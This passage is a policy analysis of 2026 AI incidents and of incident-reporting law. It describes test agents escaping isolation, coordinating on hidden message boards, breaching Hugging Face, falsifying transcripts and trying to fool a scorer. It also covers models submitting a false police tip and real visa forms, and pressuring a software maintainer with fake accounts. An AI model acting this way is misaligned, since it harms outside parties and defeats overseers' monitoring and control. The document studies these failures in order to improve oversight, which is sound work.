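In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release. It ran the models as agents in isolated computing environments, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show their full ability. Despite the isolation, the agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI gave this account in a technical report on 26 August. The report is also the main source for what the company's staff had seen beforehand.

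| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or learned |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team | An agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal software service as a message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | The service had an intruder with an administrator's powers |
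| 6 July | JFrog, the maker of the service's software | The software had a flaw, which OpenAI reported |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face, then law enforcement and the public | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, but nobody knew whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face had suffered a breach, which might have affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Agents in an ExploitGym run were behaving unexpectedly inside OpenAI's own systems |
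| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were probably investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were involved |
| 29 July to 16 August | METR, an outside evaluator | How the agents had organised the attack |

Until 11 July, OpenAI held almost all the evidence. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the responders correctly linked the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

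OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know at that point that the message board existed, or why communication between agents mattered. Yet OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days before the crash investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company cleared the board by 6 July and believed it had fixed the problem. Both accounts can be true if the rebuild wiped the board without the leaders learning what it was. The agents created another board on 8 July by a different method.

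The nearest parallel from 2001 is the "Mukhtar" case, in which the CIA had all the information it needed to identify Khalid Sheikh Mohammed but did not put it together. An outside council could have helped OpenAI only if someone in the company had thought the message board worth mentioning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the early signs as missed or not acted on by OpenAI. The 27 June alarm was one the company failed to act on, because staff saw it, traced it and let the run continue.

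Some evidence was held outside OpenAI. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. Hugging Face would have had records of the activity, but it would have looked like the work of ordinary users. The developers of ExploitGym had also warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

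### How the two companies matched their evidence

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. It considered both a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and an open-weight model as possibilities.

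Safety filters made Hugging Face's investigation harder. The company first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. No law was involved. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It did not say that the blocking delayed identification of the model involved in the incident.

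OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over parts of the company's research systems. The staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first, but on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace the credentials.

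Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its evidence, it said. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the exchange about the credentials as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* that the attacker had remained unidentified for about a week.

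This exchange is the best evidence for pooling information in any of the AI incidents. Each company had a detailed record, and shared identifiers linked the two almost at once, as a passport number can show that separate clues concern one man. The companies might have found the match on 17 July if Hugging Face had already noticed the server's name and either side had thought to compare technical details. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, where the intrusion was over by 13 July, but OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before the agents broke further into its own systems.

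The public record shows little contribution from public authorities. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, so investigators knew about the attack but had no developer to question. OpenAI's technical report describes contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and independent researchers, but mentions none with a government agency. OpenAI may still have contacted one, and whether the law required a report is a separate question.

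OpenAI was therefore slow mainly in detecting the intrusion. Eight days passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face and the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI needed one more day to connect the two. Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly but could not trace it. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials the same day it found them, and neither company's account mentions a law that kept it from sharing information.

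OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement knowing what to look for. The alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

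### METR's investigation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

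OpenAI explained the attack as an attempt by the agents to cheat by looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing impossible tasks. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others as part of this effort. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

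The difference affects what other developers should look for. If the agents were only seeking answers, keeping answers off the internet would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to defeat the scoring, any large test containing impossible tasks could produce similar behaviour. Two investigations with access to the same company's records led to different warnings, which supports Richard Posner's point that people with all the information may still interpret it differently.

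METR's report is much weaker evidence about who knew what. OpenAI limited its scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the signals missed in May and June. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but they do not prove that it disclosed every signal.

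The terms also gave OpenAI some influence. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their findings.

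### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public healthcare costs in Australia entered parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government regarded as closed. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the government said the agent had reached both public and non-public files.

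The access was less alarming than Albanese's word "hack" suggests. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) says the portal existed to give anonymous visitors statistics about health programmes. OpenAI said its model had reached aggregate figures and the names of internal files, and neither side had evidence that it had reached patients' records. Albanese also said the model had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, and forensic investigators were still examining the claim in late September.

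OpenAI had the record of what its model did, and the Australian government had the servers where any new files would be. Comparing the two is the obvious way to settle the disagreement, but that could not begin until OpenAI notified the agency.

The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it took to decide to report it, so the figure alone does not show how long the company knew. OpenAI should not have had trouble working out whom to tell, since the portal belonged to a government service. Another 14 days passed between the report and the public announcement. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found evidence of delays and worries in Canberra in officials' emails and texts, so OpenAI did not cause all of the delay. No law appears to have prevented an earlier warning.

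### What Anthropic found in its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and found that its models had broken into three other organisations, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic already had the evidence, and OpenAI's public disclosure gave it a reason to look by showing that such a thing could happen. News of an arrest had a similar effect on American officials in December 1999.

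But the review was designed to check only whether models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, so it was poorly suited to finding misconduct by models that were supposed to be online. One such case had occurred on 18 July. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

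Claude's false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police went into their records, but the notification email went to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. Anthropic disclosed it publicly on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police said they had never passed the tip on for investigation and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

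The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Most of that time passed before the incident was discovered, since the public disclosure came within 11 days of the discovery. The police had the tip throughout, but they could not have known from its contents that a machine had written it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) included the information the police lacked, which was Anthropic's explanation of the test.

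Anthropic's tests also submitted 20 temporary visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (5 December 2026) reports that the department had processed none of them when they were discovered. As in Philadelphia, a government office had received the material, but only the developer could readily tell where it came from. The August applications came after Anthropic's large review, which had not led to monitoring that could catch a different kind of mistake in time. In October the company said it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

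Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer's search is complete. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not said how often in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their permitted environments, whether it had told any government body or affected party, or whether it could affirm that the three intrusions were the only ones. The letter does not show whether Anthropic lacked the answers and needed a better search, or had them and chose not to give them, in which case the delay was in deciding to disclose.

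### A test run by a government evaluator

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 itself in a July test, so it recorded what the model did. The institute gave the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

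The maintainer could have seen the code and the accounts, but would have had difficulty establishing that one model was behind them all. This incident fits the premise that evidence was dispersed better than the Philadelphia tip does, because the evaluator had the record of the test, the developer understood the model's training, and an outsider saw the effects. Jen Easterly appears to have been referring to the incident in late August, so the basic facts became public within weeks. Those dates do not show a clear delay at any stage, or that a law caused one.

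### A threat in chat logs

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the danger came from a ChatGPT user. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the user's account after its systems flagged the user's conversations for violence. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it. It later said it had not identified a credible and imminent plan for serious physical harm, its threshold for contacting the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

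OpenAI had detected the conversations and connected them to an account about eight months earlier. It also knew which force to consider telling, so the delay came from deciding whether to tell the police. OpenAI attributed that decision to its own threshold for reporting rather than a legal prohibition, although privacy law does affect what a company may share about its users.

The police held other evidence. After the shooting, they said officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns that they later returned. Someone with both the conversations and the record of those visits would have had more reason to worry than OpenAI or the police had alone. The case resembles Fort Hood, where one office had Nidal Hasan's emails and his colleagues had seen his behaviour. Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.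 A lower threshold for reporting would also mean reporting many people who would never hurt anyone.

### The delays compared

The CIA learned about Mihdhar's visa more than 19 months before the FBI started looking for him. Of the AI cases, only Tumbler Ridge clearly fits this pattern, in which one organisation knew something important and did not tell another.

| Case and date of event | Who held the evidence | When the holder noticed | When others learned | Main delay | Law against telling |
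|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar's visa, 5 January 2000 | CIA | At once, but not its importance | FBI, August 2001 | Deciding to tell | None |
| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Companies matched evidence on 20 July | Detecting at OpenAI; tracing at Hugging Face | None apparent |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI and the Australian government | By 10 September | Services Australia, 10 September | Detecting or deciding to tell | None apparent |
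| Anthropic's three intrusions, before the July 2026 review | Mostly Anthropic | After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Public, days after that disclosure | Detecting | None apparent |
| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | Mostly Anthropic | By 5 December | Public, by 5 December | Probably detecting | None apparent |
| Philadelphia tip, 18 July 2026 | Mostly Anthropic | 28 September | Public, 9 October | Detecting | None apparent |
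| Claude Mythos 5 test, July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | By late August | Public, apparently by late August | No clear delay | None apparent |
| Tumbler Ridge, 10 February 2026 | OpenAI and the police | June 2025 | Police, after the shooting | Deciding to tell | None cited |

Working out whom to tell was not the main problem in any of these cases, but it could become the main problem if a model affected a company in a country where the developer had no contacts, or if the developer could not identify the victim from the logs.

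Most of the AI delays were also much shorter than the CIA's, but a short delay matters more with software agents, which work faster than the hijackers did. The agents at Hugging Face went from running commands on one part of its system to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Experts meeting weekly would have been too slow to stop that attack, though they might have noticed the signals of May and June if OpenAI had brought them to a meeting.

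### Where AI differs from 2001

No American agency in 2001 had a full record of the plot, but an AI developer often has a record of every step its model took, and sometimes of the written reasoning behind each step. Investigators can also run the model again, which they could not do with the hijackers. After the July test, the UK institute replayed the scenario and found that telling Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

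But a complete log is useful only if somebody examines it. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and their data still missed a small part of the activity. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if the agents had run a different command. OpenAI found that none of the falsification attempts it had observed affected the logs its own monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, so outside investigators would need to know which record they were getting.

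The danger may also come from the developer's own product. The CIA had no commercial interest in Mihdhar and would have gained by exposing him. A developer that reports an incident risks lawsuits, bad publicity and questions about its next model, so it has a reason to search less thoroughly or to describe its findings narrowly. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish embarrassing findings in 2026, but outsiders depended on them to decide what to look for and how much to reveal. A developer can, however, stop its own model. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, whereas the FBI would first have had to find Mihdhar.

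The known incidents are also a biased sample. Developers found several of them by searching their own logs, so it is unsurprising that developers held the evidence. An incident that left small traces with several companies and agencies, none of them alarming alone, would be much harder to discover and might never be listed. Scattered evidence was not the main problem in the 2026 incidents that people found, but there is no way to tell from those incidents how many others it kept hidden.

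Scattered evidence would also matter more if the attacker ran an open-weight model, a possibility Hugging Face considered on 16 July. The model's developer would then have no logs of the attack, and only the attacker would have a complete record. The victims, the companies that rented out the computers and the police might each have part of the evidence, as the agencies did in 2001.

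## What AI developers must report and to whom

Nobody can pool evidence that a company keeps to itself, so the case for pooling depends partly on what developers must report. As of December 2026, they must report very little. California's law is in force, but state officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union's reporting requirement may not cover the breach either, and the US federal government has relied on demands and voluntary guidance.

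### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same words. The laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, any of four events counts:

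1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

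A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

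California legislators had considered a broader definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York brought key definitions into line with California's when its governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois modelled its law on the other two. Its governor signed it on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, four days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. All three states therefore use a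 threshold that California reached as a compromise before any of the 2026 incidents.

| Rule | What to report | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from deciding that one has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Starts 1 January 2027 |
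| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from learning such facts | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Practices from NIST, the NSA and the agency CISA | Control incident or near miss | The same three agencies | No legal deadline | Voluntary |
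| White House task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | Federal officials | Immediately | A demand, with the process still in design in October |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the New York deadline, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the recipient. The Illinois start date is less obvious because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a 2028 start for developers' safety frameworks and audits but no separate date for its reporting section. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that both states' laws take effect at the beginning of 2027.

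If an incident poses an immediate danger of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This duty is narrower than a general duty to warn about dangerous users. It probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations in June 2025, because the conversations did not fit any of the four categories.

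The reports can be brief. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the event involved internal use of a model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must separately send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for a later one.

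When the reporting period starts matters more than whether it lasts 15 days or 72 hours. In California it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which gives a hesitant company some room to keep investigating before deciding that it has discovered one. In New York and Illinois it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by postponing a decision. But no period starts while the evidence is in a log that nobody has read. Even if the false tip to the Philadelphia police had been reportable, none of these laws would have required a report during the 72 days before Anthropic found it.

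### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the definition. They ruled out the first three categories because each requires actual harm. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, but they injured nobody and did nothing close to $1 billion of damage. That left the fourth category, which applies only when all three of its elements are present.

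The first is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might qualify, since they had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's evaluation with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and no public information in July showed whether they had tried to hide their actions. The evidence is stronger now, because Wijk and colleagues found falsified transcripts and apparent attempts to fool the scorer. The falsification may not have reached the logs that OpenAI's monitors use, but a failed attempt may still count, because the definition refers to deception used "to subvert" controls and does not mention success. It is less clear whether a test's scoring program is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

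The second element excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI did not design ExploitGym to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

The third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that a breach with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. But hundreds of agents cooperated in attacking an outside company without being told to, which is evidence about how well a developer could control similar models in a more dangerous setting. The definition does not specify how large an increase is material.

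California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow's conclusion is defensible because of the third element. But he stated it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he did not have the public evidence on deception now available.

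Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the breach, and OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an interest in saying so, and was running for Congress at the time.

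Arnold and Llerena object that the definition is circular. A report is supposed to help officials find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the developer has to file one only after reaching that conclusion itself. The developer also has the most to lose from reaching it.

Even a clear duty to report would have added little in this case. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a report to California would have been due in early August. The company announced its involvement on 21 July and later published far more than the form requires. Officials lacked information about the agents' earlier rule-breaking in May and June, but no state's definition clearly covers those events, because they had not yet harmed anyone.

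### The EU's duty and its investigation

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The article, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission has published a template for the reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

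DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

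This definition is broader than the American one, because one serious injury can be enough and the developer does not have to show any deception. But it still depends on harm, and Fischer and Presta doubt that it covers the Hugging Face breach, which caused none of the four results. The European Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

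OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. Fischer and Presta, citing a Euronews report of 14 October, write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By 31 July, Commission officials were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' intrusions, according to Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office could not yet compel answers. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

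The EU's main advantage may be its ability to ask further questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand technical documents from a developer, who risks a fine for not responding or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission has also started to use its powers beyond the breach. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had asked several unnamed developers about their cybersecurity, safety and copyright practices. A regulator that can ask questions has less need for a perfect definition, provided it hears about the event.

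OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked in May. The incident did no damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so this is another report the law may not have required. Voluntary reports are useful, but a regulator cannot rely on them, because a company can stop filing them when they become inconvenient and a less cooperative rival may never start.

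The EU rules may also fit poorly with incidents that involve many agents. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming one agent, one event and a simple chain of causes. The piece mentions Article 73, which sets a separate reporting duty, but the same problem would arise with the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent took one small step, a form designed for a single malfunction would not describe what happened.

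### Federal requests and proposals

No federal law clearly requires an American developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. The White House began to act in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip and other unintended actions. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately disclose any incident with their models and remedy the harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these steps but mentions no statute behind the demand. Companies that want good relations with the government have reason to comply, but it is unclear what penalty they would face if they did not.

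The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. The practices are voluntary, but their definitions fit the events of 2026 better than those in the state laws do.

The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines its operator's safeguards. Those safeguards are the rules, controls and security measures that limit the task or let humans oversee it. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was. It is not a control incident if an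 outsider's malicious instructions were the primary cause of the agent's actions.

A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies set up channels through which developers can report both incidents and near misses to them. They also ask developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

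Hoefer thinks Anthropic's visa applications look much like a control incident, because the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but submitted the real one. An agent's reaching the internet in May, against OpenAI's rules, would probably qualify too, and the message board that staff traced on 27 June was at least a near miss. A company following the practices might therefore have told the government about the board two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need even to stop the run, and people who judge an event harmless are unlikely to report it voluntarily.

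Congress has not yet required AI developers to report incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. As introduced, it would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new official in the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers would have to be reported even if they caused no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control of a model. An escape from a test environment would probably count as loss of control, although the July text did not make this clear. It also gave the new official no power to demand documents, so the official might be unable to obtain details missing from a report.

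None of the main federal proposals had become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by the newsletter Transformer. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have displaced the three states' reporting rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could learn about an event like the June message board without waiting for the company to report it. Requiring approval before release would help less, because OpenAI never intended to release one of the two models involved in the breach.

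### Whether to require reports of near misses

The strongest recent case for a lower threshold is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. GovAI, a research organisation, observes that the public learned about the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It recommends making near misses reportable and covering events during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways of identifying whose agent did something, and rules on what data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had done so. (The brief also proposes trying out safe harbours for early reports.)

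Arnold and Llerena reach a similar position by considering the purpose of reporting. They argue that if developers report only deaths and enormous losses, governments will mostly receive news they already have. They would instead require reports of events likely to change how officials understand the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or cybersecurity, and failures of safety measures. Because this list would go out of date, they want regulators to have limited power to revise it.

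The objection that reporting takes too much work is the easiest to answer. A date and a few sentences take little time to write, and Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a simple notice during an emergency and the details afterwards. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. The work increases if every report leads to an investigation, so a low reporting threshold works best when the first report is short.

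Too many trivial reports would be a more serious danger. METR, the outside evaluator, has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a large developer might have thousands to report. As an illustration, if 1 per cent of the 141,000 test runs Anthropic reviewed had contained a minor attempt to get round a rule, a duty to report each one would have produced about 1,400 reports along with the three intrusions that mattered. Analysts coped badly with that kind of mixture at the fusion centres and in the Abdulmutallab case.

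This is a good argument against reporting every near miss separately, but not against collecting them. Developers could report individually any case in which an agent left its test environment, reached a system that belonged to someone else or tampered with its own logs. For attempts that the controls stopped, they could report totals every few months, with a few examples. A sudden rise in the totals would be informative even if no single attempt was.

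The hardest objection to a reporting duty is that it can discourage companies from looking for problems. A company with excellent monitoring will discover more near misses than a careless one, file more reports and appear more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena describe a related case, in which a company has to report only what emerges from a risk assessment, but no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be. The company then has a reason to do a poor assessment or none. They propose minimum requirements for the assessment. GovAI's proposed rules on keeping data would also help, by making it easier to discover later that a company had not looked, though neither measure would remove the incentive altogether.

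*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine safety-critical industries and finds a conflict between helping an industry learn from mistakes and holding companies responsible. Few reporting systems do both well, because people report less openly to an agency that might fine them. Near misses are mainly useful for learning, which suggests that they should go through a different channel from serious incidents. Federal and state arrangements are moving in roughly this direction. Near misses go to three federal agencies under a voluntary scheme, while the states require reports of the worst events and penalise companies that fail to file them.

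People other than developers may also have incidents to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. The three state AI laws require only developers to report incidents. An evaluator that runs a test has no such duty, although the UK's AI Security Institute held the record of the Claude Mythos 5 incident. Victims and other members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office must review only developers' reports.

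### Missing reports and missing exchange

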